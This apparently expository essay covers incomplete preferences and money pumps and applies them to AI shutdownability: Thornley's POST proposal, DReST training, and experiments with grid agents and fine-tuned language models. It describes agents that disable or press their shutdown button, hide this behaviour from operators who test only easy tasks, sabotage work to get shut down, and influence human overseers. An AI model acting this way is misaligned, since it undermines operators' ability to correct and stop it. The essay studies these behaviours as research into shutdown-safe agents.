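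Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for inferring someone's preferences by their method. A person who takes x over y 99 percent of the time is classed as indifferent, although they more plausibly prefer x and occasionally slip. For a consistent selector, the method makes the opposite error and infers a preference that isn't there. The woman who cannot rank music against either law career, but always picks music, is assigned the strict ranking music, better-paid law, ordinary law. Her picks satisfy all of the axioms because that ranking could have produced them. The method wrongly assumes that she gives every undominated option some chance, and nothing in her picks can show that this assumption is false.

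Beresteanu and Rigotti assume nothing about how people choose between options they can't rank, so they get ranges instead of exact answers. If 60 percent of people choose x over y, the share who strictly prefer x could be anything from zero to 60 percent.

The range narrows if something unrelated to preferences changes what people choose. Suppose x gets 60 percent of the vote when it comes first on a ballot and 45 percent when it comes second. Everyone who prefers x votes for it in both cases, so at most 45 percent prefer x. Likewise, at most 40 percent prefer y, which is its share when x comes first. At least 15 percent of voters therefore have no strict preference. Beresteanu and Rigotti count this as evidence of gaps in preferences because they assume, as is common in such models, that exact indifference is too rare to matter.

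They apply the method to two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court, using precinct results from Lorain County. Ohio changes the order of candidates from precinct to precinct and doesn't show judicial candidates' parties on the ballot. More than 20 percent of those who went to the polls skipped these races. Ballot order had a noticeable but small effect on the estimates.

A voter who breaks ties by a private rule, such as alphabetical order, votes the same way in every precinct. If everyone did that, ballot order would not affect the vote, and the share who prefer x could again be anywhere between zero and the share who vote for it.

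## Fixed and random choice in sequences of trades

An agent with gaps in its preferences can end up worse off after a series of choices, even if no single choice goes against its preferences. This happens to the woman if she swaps better-paid law for music and then music for ordinary law.

Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) asks which patterns of preference would lead an otherwise rational agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even if it knew in advance which decisions it would face. The best-known pumps exploit cyclic preferences. Someone who starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap around the cycle and end up back at A with less money.

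Cyclic preferences require these swaps. The woman's preferences have no cycle and only permit her swaps, so whether she loses depends on how she chooses when she has no preference.

### Tossing a coin at every trade

If she tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, she makes both swaps one time in four. Someone who wants to exploit her can also keep offering swaps. Whenever she has a legal job, he offers her music, and whenever she has music, he offers her the last legal job at $100 less. She accepts each offer half the time, so a full round takes four offers on average and lowers her legal salary by $100. After 400 offers, that salary will be about $10,000 lower, provided she has no preference between music and law at any salary in that range.

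Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, shows that agents who systematically randomize between options they can't compare may lose money over a sequence of decisions. They can avoid these losses by deliberately selecting one of the options instead. They lose nothing by randomizing when they are indifferent between the options.

The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from a gap. If the woman were indifferent between music and better-paid law, she would prefer music to any legal job that paid less. She might toss a coin over the first swap, but she would refuse the second. If she has a gap instead, she has no preference against the second swap either.

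This kind of randomizing may not be rare. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) conclude from an experiment on choice under uncertainty that people deliberately randomize because they are indifferent, because they want to hedge, or because their preferences are incomplete. Danan's argument applies to the last of these.

### Fixed rules, one trade at a time

Suppose instead the woman uses a consistent selector and treats each offer as a menu of two options, the one she has and the one she could swap it for. By the theorem for consistent selectors, her picks follow a linear order that respects her preferences. She swaps only for higher-ranked options and refuses only lower-ranked ones, so she ends up with the highest-ranked option she held or was offered, and she can't prefer any of the others to it.

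So a consistent selector can't be pumped, even if the agent never looks ahead, but the agent can still miss a gain. Suppose the woman has the ordinary law job, and the firm will offer her the better-paid law job only if she first moves to music. An agent that looks only at the current offer may never find out about the better job.

The table shows where she ends up under several rules. In the first sequence, she starts with better-paid law and can swap it for music, then music for ordinary law. In the second, she starts with ordinary law and can swap it for music, then music for better-paid law.

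| Rule for each single trade | Better-paid law, then music, then ordinary law | Ordinary law, then music, then better-paid law |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss if there is no preference | Better-paid law 1/2, music 1/4, ordinary law 1/4 | Ordinary law 1/2, music 1/4, better-paid law 1/4 |
| Swap only for something strictly preferred | Better-paid law | Ordinary law |
| List: better-paid law, ordinary law, music | Better-paid law | Ordinary law |
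| List: better-paid law, music, ordinary law | Better-paid law | Better-paid law |
| List: music, better-paid law, ordinary law | Music | Music |
| List: ordinary law, music, better-paid law | Ordinary law | Ordinary law |

In both sequences, ordinary law is a bad result, because she could have had better-paid law.

An agent that swaps only for something it strictly prefers can't lose in the first sequence, since every swap is an improvement. In the second sequence it turns down music, so it never gets the chance to take better-paid law. The first list has the same fault, but the cause there is short-sightedness, since an agent with a complete ranking that puts ordinary law above music would lose just as much.

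The last list is inconsistent because it puts ordinary law before better-paid law, with music in between. With this list, she loses in both sequences every time.

An exploiter can also repeat the loss. Take an agent that prefers x to x⁻ (a slightly worse version of x) and x⁻ to y, does not rank z against any of them, and uses the list y, z, x, x⁻. Starting with x, it makes three swaps:

- It swaps x for z, because z comes earlier on the list.
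- It swaps z for y, because y comes earlier still.
- It swaps y for x⁻, because it prefers x⁻.

It was already worse off with y. The third swap improves its position a little and lets it start another round. Suppose x is a legal job at $80,000, y is one at $60,000 and z is music, and the list ranks music ahead of every legal job that pays more than $60,000. If each round takes $1,000 off the salary, the agent can go through nineteen rounds and end up with $61,000. The coin tosser loses only some of the time, but this agent makes every swap. So Danan's advice to select deliberately works for a fixed rule only if the rule's picks are consistent with one another.

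### Looking ahead

An agent can lose to a better-informed exploiter without being irrational, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole sequence of trades in advance.

If an agent with a consistent selector knows which final outcomes it can reach, it can pick the one its order ranks highest and make the trades that lead there. Some of the other outcomes become unreachable along the way, but contraction consistency ensures that its pick stays the same. It therefore never has a reason to change its plan, and it couldn't have reached anything it prefers to its pick.

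An agent with an inconsistent list may change its mind partway through a sequence of choices. Suppose the woman's list is ordinary law, music, better-paid law. This week she can accept better-paid law or wait, and if she waits, she will choose between ordinary law and music next week. She rules out ordinary law because better-paid law is better, and she waits for music because it comes before better-paid law on her list. A week later, better-paid law is gone, so nothing rules out ordinary law, which is first on her list. She takes it, although she could have had the same career with better pay.

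She could avoid this by predicting her own choices. If she knows she would take ordinary law next week, her choice now is in effect between ordinary and better-paid law, so she takes better-paid law. Reasoning from the last decision back to the first is called backward induction.

But backward induction doesn't protect her in every sequence. One of Gustafsson's money pumps, designed for agents with cyclic preferences, also works against an agent with an inconsistent list. Suppose an agent with the list y, z, x, x⁻ starts with x and knows that it will get up to three offers: x⁻, then y, then z. Accepting any of them ends the sequence. At the last offer, it would swap x for z, so at the second offer it would be choosing between y and z, and would take y. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between x⁻ and y, and it takes x⁻, even though it could have kept x by refusing all three offers.

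### Does avoiding losses require complete preferences?

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences do worse by their own standards than they would with more complete ones, and so will tend to complete their preferences. In their example, two people have to agree on a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Each can veto any swap.

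Together, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the others. They behave like the agent that swaps only for something it strictly prefers. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would prefer pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a randomized contract made in advance. For example, suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will be able to swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If both can veto swaps, they keep what they started with. Suppose instead that John agrees not to veto the first swap, and a coin toss determines whether David gives up his veto on the second. They still end up with anchovy half the time, but the other half of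 the time they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both are better off.

If David gives up his veto, the pair now ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. If he keeps it, they rank pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom but leave pepperoni and anchovy unranked against each other, which can count as a tie. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever one option is preferred to another and a third is unranked against both, at least if the right trades can come up. If no three options fit that pattern, every unranked pair can count as a tie, and the preferences fit a utility function. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize utility.

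They acknowledged two weak points. The two people are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. They also have to agree about which trades are likely, or there may be no contract both would accept.

### Thornley's reply

Thornley's main objection is that the argument covers only one trading policy, the veto. He proposes that the agent instead reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something it prefers, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that has ordinary law and knows that music leads to better-paid law will then swap to music, and may either stop there or go on to better-paid law. It won't keep ordinary law, so there is nothing for a contract to improve.

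This requires the agent to look ahead. Thornley says that if it can't, it won't know that it missed better-paid law, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come.

Thornley responded by treating such a trade as a lottery. Suppose the woman has ordinary law and thinks that moving to music gives her an even chance of an offer of better-paid law, which she would accept. She is then choosing between ordinary law and a lottery over music and better-paid law. If she prefers the lottery, she takes it, and if she doesn't, keeping ordinary law doesn't go against any of her preferences.

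One commenter found this unsatisfying. Whatever happens, moving to music never leaves her with something she likes less than ordinary law, and it may leave her with something she likes more. It seems that she ought to prefer it. But Thornley showed that a general principle of this kind produces a cycle. Compare these four prospects, all of which depend on the same coin toss:

- music, however the coin lands;
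- worse-paid music on heads, better-paid law on tails;
- ordinary law, however the coin lands;
- worse-paid law on heads, better-paid music on tails.

Each prospect is better than the next on one side of the coin and unranked against it on the other. The last is related to the first in the same way, since better-paid music beats music on tails. If she followed the principle everywhere, she would prefer each prospect to the next and the last to the first, so her preferences would be cyclic. She can reject the principle and keep the gaps in her preferences, but then she may turn down a trade that, by her own preferences, could not have left her worse off.

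Thornley also questioned what a far-sighted designer gains by completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B without knowing what comes next. With a probability of one half, choosing B would lead to an improved A, and otherwise choosing A would lead to an improved B. If the agent takes A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so fixing its choice in advance doesn't help. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, always taking B lowers that probability to 0.4, but the agent then never ends up with A or the improved B. So the case for completing the preferences depends on which trades are likely.

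### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen turns the idea of planning ahead into a precise rule. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which comes from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent first discards every option to which it prefers another. It then discards any remaining option if it is indifferent between that option and a discarded one. If its preferences are transitive, the second step removes nothing, so exactly the undominated options remain.

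Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable if it is strongly maximal among the plans still available and no other plan that is also strongly maximal among them was more choiceworthy earlier.

The second test stops the first money pump. Suppose the woman has moved from better-paid law to music, and can now go on to ordinary law. Music and ordinary law are now both strongly maximal, because she doesn't rank them. But at the start, music was acceptable and ordinary law was not, because she preferred better-paid law to it. So she has to keep music. The test only decides between plans she doesn't rank, so she never has to act against a current preference.

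Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit that. Gaps don't make an agent exploitable, even if it is short-sighted, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The woman risks failing to be opportunistic, and Petersen proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this.

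An agent that knows what is coming can end up with any outcome that was undominated at the start, and with no others. A similar guarantee holds when chance events occur along the way. For an agent that replans at each step, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption if the agent uses backward induction instead.

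These results concern losses the agent could foresee. An agent that doesn't know a path leads to something better may miss the better outcome, whether or not its preferences are complete.

### When earlier choices narrow later ones

Avoiding losses in this way can shrink the set of options the agent may choose, which Petersen calls trammelling. With enough trammelling, the agent would end up acting on a complete ranking.

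Petersen argues that trammelling does not occur if the agent knows the possible sequences of choices, or at least has beliefs about all of them. Such an agent chooses whole plans, and the plans that were acceptable at the start remain acceptable as it carries them out. It later rejects only outcomes it would have rejected at the start.

The harder case is an agent that discovers options it had never considered. Suppose the woman turns down better-paid law for music, expecting no further offers, and is then offered ordinary law. She has no preference between music and ordinary law, but if she switches, she will be worse off than if she had accepted better-paid law. To avoid this she has to refuse, so her earlier choice now requires her to act as if she preferred music to ordinary law.

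Two results show limits on trammelling. If the agent discovers new sequences of choices but no new outcomes, any option that was acceptable at first and is still available remains acceptable, so trammelling doesn't happen. If the agent discovers new outcomes, the limit depends on how the options are grouped.

Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. If its preferences are transitive and chance plays no part, then we can pick a best option from each group so that the agent can always choose freely among the ones picked. The woman may lose the freedom to choose between music and ordinary law, but not between music and better-paid law.

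The translating agent's options fall into two groups, short trajectories and long ones. If it turns down l1, it may no longer be able to take l2, but no number of trades will settle a choice between s1 and l1. The result is weaker for preferences that don't divide the options into separate groups.

### Did the completion happen at the start?

Wentworth wasn't persuaded that this solves the problem. As he understood it, the agent picks one of its acceptable plans when it is switched on, and from then on acts as if it had a complete ranking that agrees with the plan. Trammelling would then all happen in the first moment. He argued that the plans the machine might have chosen don't help us much in predicting what it will do.

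Petersen answered that choosing a plan doesn't change which plans were acceptable, just as picking music from a menu doesn't show a preference for it. He argued that the agent has no reason to make one acceptable outcome more likely at the expense of another, because it doesn't mind which it gets. He agreed that this alone would not make an agent safe to shut down, which is why Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

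Wentworth noticed during the exchange that the two were partly using different notions of preference. The rule takes the agent's preferences as an input, while he was asking which preferences the agent's behaviour would reveal. He then restated his question, asking whether an agent following the rule would still have a gap in its revealed preferences in an environment where many trades are possible.

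Another participant pointed to a case where the agent has to cross a gap. If it can choose A or B, and can later swap B for A⁺, any agent that foresees this and wants to avoid a loss must take B first. At that step it behaves as if it preferred B to A. Petersen replied that B and A⁺ are both still acceptable final outcomes, so neither has become mandatory. Both descriptions are correct. How much it matters that an agent will cross a gap to reach something better depends on what is on the other side, which becomes important when the two sides are different shutdown times.

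### Fixing the pick among acceptable plans

Dynamic Strong Maximality leaves open how the agent picks one of its acceptable plans. Petersen remarked that the agent might always choose one option, always choose another, or switch between them. His limits on trammelling hold in all of these cases, because they concern which options the agent may choose.

An agent that always picks by the same consistent order behaves as Wentworth describes. It heads for the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, as an agent with a complete ranking would in every sequence of choices. The second test in Petersen's rule then makes no difference, as long as the agent can keep what it has. Whatever it holds ranks above everything it turned down, and so above any worse version of those options. A woman whose order puts music first would refuse ordinary law even if she had never heard of better-paid law. There is no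 trammelling, but only because an agent that follows a fixed order never uses the freedom that trammelling would take away.

With an inconsistent list, the second test does make a difference. Suppose the agent with the list y, z, x waits instead of taking x, and then has to choose between y and z. The test rules out y, so the agent takes z. If it faces y and z without having turned down x, it takes y. The agent suffers no foreseeable loss, and no single ranking fits both choices. But its pick depends on its history as well as its menu, so it is no longer using a selector.

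Random choice can be just as safe if the agent tosses a coin once to choose among its acceptable plans and then sticks to the result. Gustafsson criticizes sticking to a plan as a defence for agents with cyclic preferences, who must choose against a preference at some point to do it. But as Thornley notes, an agent with gaps only has to use its earlier plan to break ties. If it starts again from the same position, it can toss the coin again and end up somewhere else.

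An agent can choose at random in a sequence of trades without ending up with something worse than an option it could have kept or taken, provided it remembers what it has given up or turned down. It must refuse any offer that it disprefers to one of those options, and accept any offer that it prefers to what it has. It can toss a coin to decide on any other offer. Under these rules, the coin tosser that lost $100 a round would have refused the first pay cut.

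The translating agent would need to remember only the best short trajectory and the best long trajectory it has turned down, because every other trajectory it rejected is at most as good as the best of its kind. If it loses this record between trades, an exploiter can pump it again, whereas an agent with a consistent order needs no record.

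## Fixed choice between shutting down earlier and later

An agent that follows a consistent order can trade safely without remembering what it has turned down. But whenever the translating agent has to choose between shutting down at noon and at six, such an order also determines which it picks, though its designer wanted it to have no preference between them.

### What POST asks for

Thornley calls the target Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time, and none between trajectories that end at different times. The preferences it does have make it useful, and they can be almost anything without leading it to resist shutdown. For example, Thornley argues that even an agent that cares only about making paperclips, the standard example of a machine with the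 wrong goal, won't resist shutdown if it satisfies POST and a few other conditions.

Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, after training agents to always do what people want and making them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The first two depend on complicated human preferences. For instance, avoiding early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. POST depends only on when the agent shuts down, which a trainer can easily observe.

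POST requires wider preferential gaps than people usually have. Thornley has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, even if the mint comes with chocolate chips, but he would choose pistachio if the mint had raisins. Under POST, an agent has no preference between shutting down at noon and at six, however much either option is improved or worsened.

Thornley also defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers x to y if it would choose x every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. He uses this definition because behaviour is what matters for shutdown, and doesn't claim that it matches the word's ordinary meaning. By this definition, an agent with a selector has no gaps. If a designer gave the translating agent a table of preferences with gaps and then added a priority list, the agent would violate POST from its first choice. This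 is why the proposal trains agents to choose randomly between lengths. Thornley considers defining a lack of preference as sticking with the status quo, but objects that some menus have no obvious status quo.

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth argues that the behaviour we want from the agent implies a gap in its revealed preferences. He imagines three outcomes, A1, A2 and B1, with the shutdown button in one state in A1 and A2 and in the other state in B1. We want the agent to spend resources on turning A1 into A2, because that is its job, but not on moving between B1 and either A outcome. If an agent spends resources exactly when it prefers the result, the agent we want must prefer A2 to A1 and have no preference between B1 and either of them, which is a gap. Thornley endorsed this argument in a comment on the piece.

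### The six rankings as attitudes to a button

By the theorem for consistent selectors, a translating agent with such a selector acts on one of the six linear completions of its preferences. Each completion strictly ranks every short trajectory against every long one. To see what this means for shutdown, suppose the agent has a button and every outcome is certain.

On some days, the operators plan to press the button at noon. If the agent leaves it alone, it translates five documents by then (s1), or four if the texts are hard (s2). It can also disable the button, which loses it one document, and translate eight by six o'clock (l2).

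On other days, the operators don't plan to press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it translates nine documents by six o'clock (l1), or eight if the texts are hard (l2). It can also press the button itself, which again means translating one fewer document, and shut down at noon with four translated (s2).

| Linear order, best first | Disables the button | Presses the button itself |
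|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, l1, l2 | Never | Always |
| s1, l1, s2, l2 | Never | If the texts are hard |
| l1, s1, s2, l2 | Never | If the texts are hard |
| s1, l1, l2, s2 | If the texts are hard | Never |
| l1, s1, l2, s2 | If the texts are hard | Never |
| l1, l2, s1, s2 | Always | Never |

Whatever ranking the designer chooses, the agent sometimes gives up a document to change when it shuts down. When the texts are hard, it has to choose between s2 and l2. If it ranks s2 higher, it presses the button, and if it ranks l2 higher, it disables the button.

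The four orders that trade length against quality can also hide this behaviour. Operators who tested the agent with the order s1, l1, l2, s2 only on easy texts would see it leave the button alone every time, and wouldn't find out that it disables the button on hard texts.

An agent that seeks early shutdown isn't safe either. It could behave badly on purpose to get itself shut down (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*).

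An agent that tosses a coin also disables the button half the time in these examples, so the agent shouldn't decide at random whether to disable its button. Thornley and his co-authors train agents to choose randomly between certain outcomes because they expect this to affect how the agents act under uncertainty. A deployed agent is uncertain when it will shut down, and they argue that an agent with no preference between shutting down earlier and later won't give anything up to change the odds. That argument is about lotteries, and it needs further assumptions about how the agent ranks them.

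### Why an inconsistent list doesn't help

Every consistent selector amounts to a ranking of lengths, but an inconsistent one doesn't necessarily leave the agent neutral. With the list s2, l2, s1, l1, the agent interferes with the button in both directions when the texts are easy. If the operators plan to press the button, the agent has to choose between s1 and l2. It takes l2, which comes first on its list, so it disables the button. If they don't plan to press it, the agent has to choose between l1 and s2. It takes s2, so it presses the button. In both cases, it gives up a document to do the opposite of what the operators planned.

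Options the agent doesn't take still affect when it shuts down. Removing l1 from the full menu makes it run longer, as before. Removing s1 from a menu of s1, s2 and l2 makes it switch from l2 to s2 and shut down earlier.

Even a selector that picks short trajectories from half of all menus and long ones from the other half isn't neutral, because its choice of length on any particular menu is certain.

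### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, gives agents no reason to choose randomly. If the agent can always tell what state it is in, at least one of its best policies is deterministic. Wentworth suspected that no reward consisting of a single number could create a gap in an agent's revealed preferences. Thornley's method uses such a reward, but makes it depend on the agent's earlier choices, which the agent can't observe.

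The method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same situation many times in a series of "mini-episodes", which together form a "meta-episode". It can't tell which mini-episode it is in. In the experiments, it collects coins, and the reward for a coin in mini-episode number i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which it chose that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the agent had spread its choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times so far. The formula therefore lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen more often than that and raises it for lengths it has chosen less often.

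Suppose the translating agent faces a menu of all four trajectories twice, with documents as coins and λ = 0.9. The best short trajectory gives c/m = 5/5 and the best long one gives 9/9, so both are worth 1 before the adjustment. In the first mini-episode the exponent is zero, and the agent earns 1 whichever of the two it takes. In the second, it earns 0.9^(1/2) ≈ 0.949 if it repeats the same length and 0.9^(−1/2) ≈ 1.054 if it switches. This gives three possible totals:

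- An agent that chooses the same length twice earns 1.949.
- An agent that remembers its first choice and switches earns 2.054.
- An agent that tosses a fair coin each time earns 2.001 on average.

An agent with a memory would do best by alternating, which is also a fixed rule, so the trainers have to keep it from knowing what it chose before. Without that knowledge, an agent with any of the 512 selectors, consistent or not, takes the same trajectory from the same menu both times and earns 1.949.

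If the agent instead chooses the long trajectory with probability p, its two choices differ in length with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The agent also has a reason to take the best trajectory of the length it chooses, because taking s2 instead of s1 reduces its reward by a fifth. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, a policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within it.

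Over two mini-episodes, the coin tosser earns only slightly more than the agent with a selector, but the difference grows quickly with the number of mini-episodes. After 64 mini-episodes with the same λ, an agent that always chooses the same length has earned about 19 and the coin tosser about 67.

### Measuring neutrality

The experiments use two scores. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

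−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects on average, counting only what it could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose.

An agent with a selector always scores 0 on Neutrality, because its choice on any given menu is certain. If it prefers more coins among trajectories of the same length, it also scores 1 on Usefulness, because it never takes a dominated trajectory. The two scores therefore distinguish selectors from coin tossers, but not one selector from another. For example, an agent that always runs as long as possible gets the same scores as one that always shuts down early.

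### What the trained agents did

In their December 2025 journal paper, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to move around small grids and collect coins. In the main example, the agent shuts down after four steps unless it enters a cell with a button that delays shutdown by four more steps. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and 3 if it does. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents whose reward was the value of each coin they collected. Each agent trained for 131,072 mini-episodes, in groups of 64.

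The default agents learned to press the button almost every time. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then took the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they hadn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents.

DReST divides by m, the most that the agent could collect at each length, and m may be hard to estimate for complicated tasks. Thornley and colleagues therefore also trained agents without dividing by m, on a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth at most ten times as much as the other. An agent that chooses one length about 89% of the time scores 0.5, so an agent that scores slightly higher can still strongly favor one length.

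Cullen and colleagues moved from tables of action probabilities to neural networks, which they tested on grids not used in training. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained each agent for 100 million steps. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about coins and a button. In a later version, posted in June 2026, they used two larger language models. Each question offered the best and worst short trajectories and the best and worst long ones, the same structure as the translating agent's four trajectories. The test questions came from kinds of tasks not used in training.

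The table gives the average scores. For the two larger language models, the comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning.

| Agent | Usefulness, comparison | Neutrality, comparison | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one grid | 0.936 | 0.199 | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
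| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.944 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

On 1,000 test questions, the default Llama-3.2-3B always pressed the button and took the best coin available in the longer trajectory. The DReST version did this 436 times. The other 564 times, it left the button alone and took the best coin available in the shorter trajectory.

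The DReST agents trained with PPO and A2C collected a larger share of the coins on new grids than the default agents did, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The default agents did better on the training grids, so they may have fitted those grids too closely. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting randomly helps to prevent this.

These results show that training can make models choose randomly between lengths, which the models tested by Gu and colleagues did not do when asked to choose evenly. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave the long trajectories an average probability of 48.7 percent, compared with 99.5 percent before. But the tasks were simple. The language models answered single questions, with the length of each trajectory stated or easy to work out, and none had to carry out a long task while somebody might shut it down.

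Cullen and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to choices it hadn't covered. In 100 questions, Llama-3.2-3B could influence a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce human oversight. The default version did so 91 percent of the time and the DReST version 47 percent. The larger models faced 500 questions in which they could make a longer trajectory more likely, which would raise the expected score but lower the score for each length taken separately. Their average probability of doing so fell from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

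That is a large reduction, but influencing shutdown in a quarter of cases is still far from never doing so. Cullen and colleagues also checked whether the models had just learned to avoid influencing shutdown. Qwen3-8B still favoured influencing it when doing so improved the score for each length, and chose about evenly when doing so left those scores unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B avoided it in both cases, which suggests that it had partly learned to leave the shutdown time alone whatever the consequences.

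### Taking the most probable option

The software that runs a language model can either draw an answer at random from the model's probabilities or always take the most probable one. Developers often use the second method when they want repeatable results, but it removes the randomness that DReST creates. If a model gives the long trajectory a probability of 48.7 percent and the short one 51.3 percent, it will always shut down early. If it gives the long trajectory 50.2 percent, the average for Llama-3.1-8B after training, it will always run longer. In both cases, Neutrality falls to 0 and Usefulness stays the same.

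The trained model is then a selector, as long as the wording of the question doesn't affect its answer. Small differences left over from training determine which selector it is. The reward pushes the probabilities on each menu toward an even split, but doesn't make the remaining differences on one menu agree with those on another, so the model's choices might match one of the six rankings or contain a cycle.

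Lowering the temperature without setting it to zero does less harm than setting it to zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the split of 51.3 to 48.7 becomes about 63 to 37. A less even split shifts much more. Using the same random seed for every call is as bad as always taking the most probable answer.

On the 500 questions about influencing shutdown, however, taking the most probable option improves the result. Cullen and colleagues report that before training, influencing shutdown was the most probable option on 59 percent of the questions for Qwen3-8B and 53 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. After training, these figures fell to 0.6 percent and zero. A model run this way would almost never give something up to postpone its shutdown on these questions, even though it would always choose the same length when offered two certain trajectories. So an agent may learn from random choices during training and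 then act deterministically. But the argument from POST to shutdown behaviour assumes that the agent still chooses randomly between lengths, so these 500 questions are the main evidence about how a deterministic agent would treat shutdown.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up performance. He compares the agent to a person who argues against paying taxes. The person reasons that the authorities will either jail him or not, and that in both cases he would rather have kept the money, so he decides not to pay. He ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In the same way, an agent that does its best for each trajectory length ignores that it could choose a longer trajectory and collect more.

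In Thorstad's example, the agent has two steps, and pressing a button gives it three more. A standard agent learns to press the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer trajectory offers far more coins, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. With a choice between s1 and l1, the translating agent would average seven documents instead of nine. If the long trajectory offered 900 documents, it would average about 450.

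Cullen and colleagues accept that Usefulness isn't usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley and colleagues say they measure performance separately for each trajectory length because an agent that scored well on total coins would have to prefer longer trajectories. Similarly, if the translating agent ranked trajectories by the number of documents alone, its order would be l1, l2, s1, s2, and it would disable the button every time.

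Thornley argued that such agents could be useful before Thorstad made his objection. He argues that agents with POST and some further properties will maximize expected utility while treating the probability of each shutdown time as fixed. They would act roughly like a person who is certain that nothing can change their chance of dying at any moment, and who could still work hard and plan ahead. On this view, the agent loses performance only where it could change its own shutdown time. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this, but haven't yet trained agents with this property and measured how much they achieve overall.

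If a longer run is worth more, the operators can often let the agent run longer. The loss is harder to avoid when the agent has to keep itself running. A delivery robot that won't give up anything to avoid an early shutdown may not make a detour to charge its battery.

Thorstad doubts that the loss is necessary. His dog drops things it has picked up when he asks, although it would rather eat them. An artificial agent could likewise prefer to keep running and still shut down when someone asks. He thinks an agent that doesn't always do what we want is very different from one that would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

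Such an agent would use one ranking until somebody asks it to shut down and another afterwards. The translating agent would finish nine documents on most days and stop at noon when asked. But until somebody asks, it ranks the long trajectories first, which gives it a reason to prevent the request. Thorstad's model starts with the operators making a request or not, so it doesn't cover what the agent might do before then.

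## Choices that change the probability of shutdown

In the button examples so far, the translating agent knew exactly when each choice would shut it down. In practice an agent can usually only make an early shutdown more or less likely, so it has to choose between lotteries. A linear order of the four trajectories doesn't rank lotteries over them. Whether a hidden completion makes an agent interfere with its button therefore depends on how the completion ranks lotteries.

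### Thornley's shutdown theorem

The idea of giving agents gaps in their preferences started from Thornley's 2024 theorem, which Thorstad restates. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or press it itself. If the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it tries to prevent the pressing, and if it has the opposite preference, it presses the button. A contraction-consistent selector meets only some of the theorem's six premises.

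| Premise | What it requires | Does a consistent selector meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Menu-independence | The agent ranks two options the same way on every menu | Yes |
| Transitivity | If x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z | Yes |
| Monotonicity | A higher chance of the better of two lotteries is better | Not necessarily |
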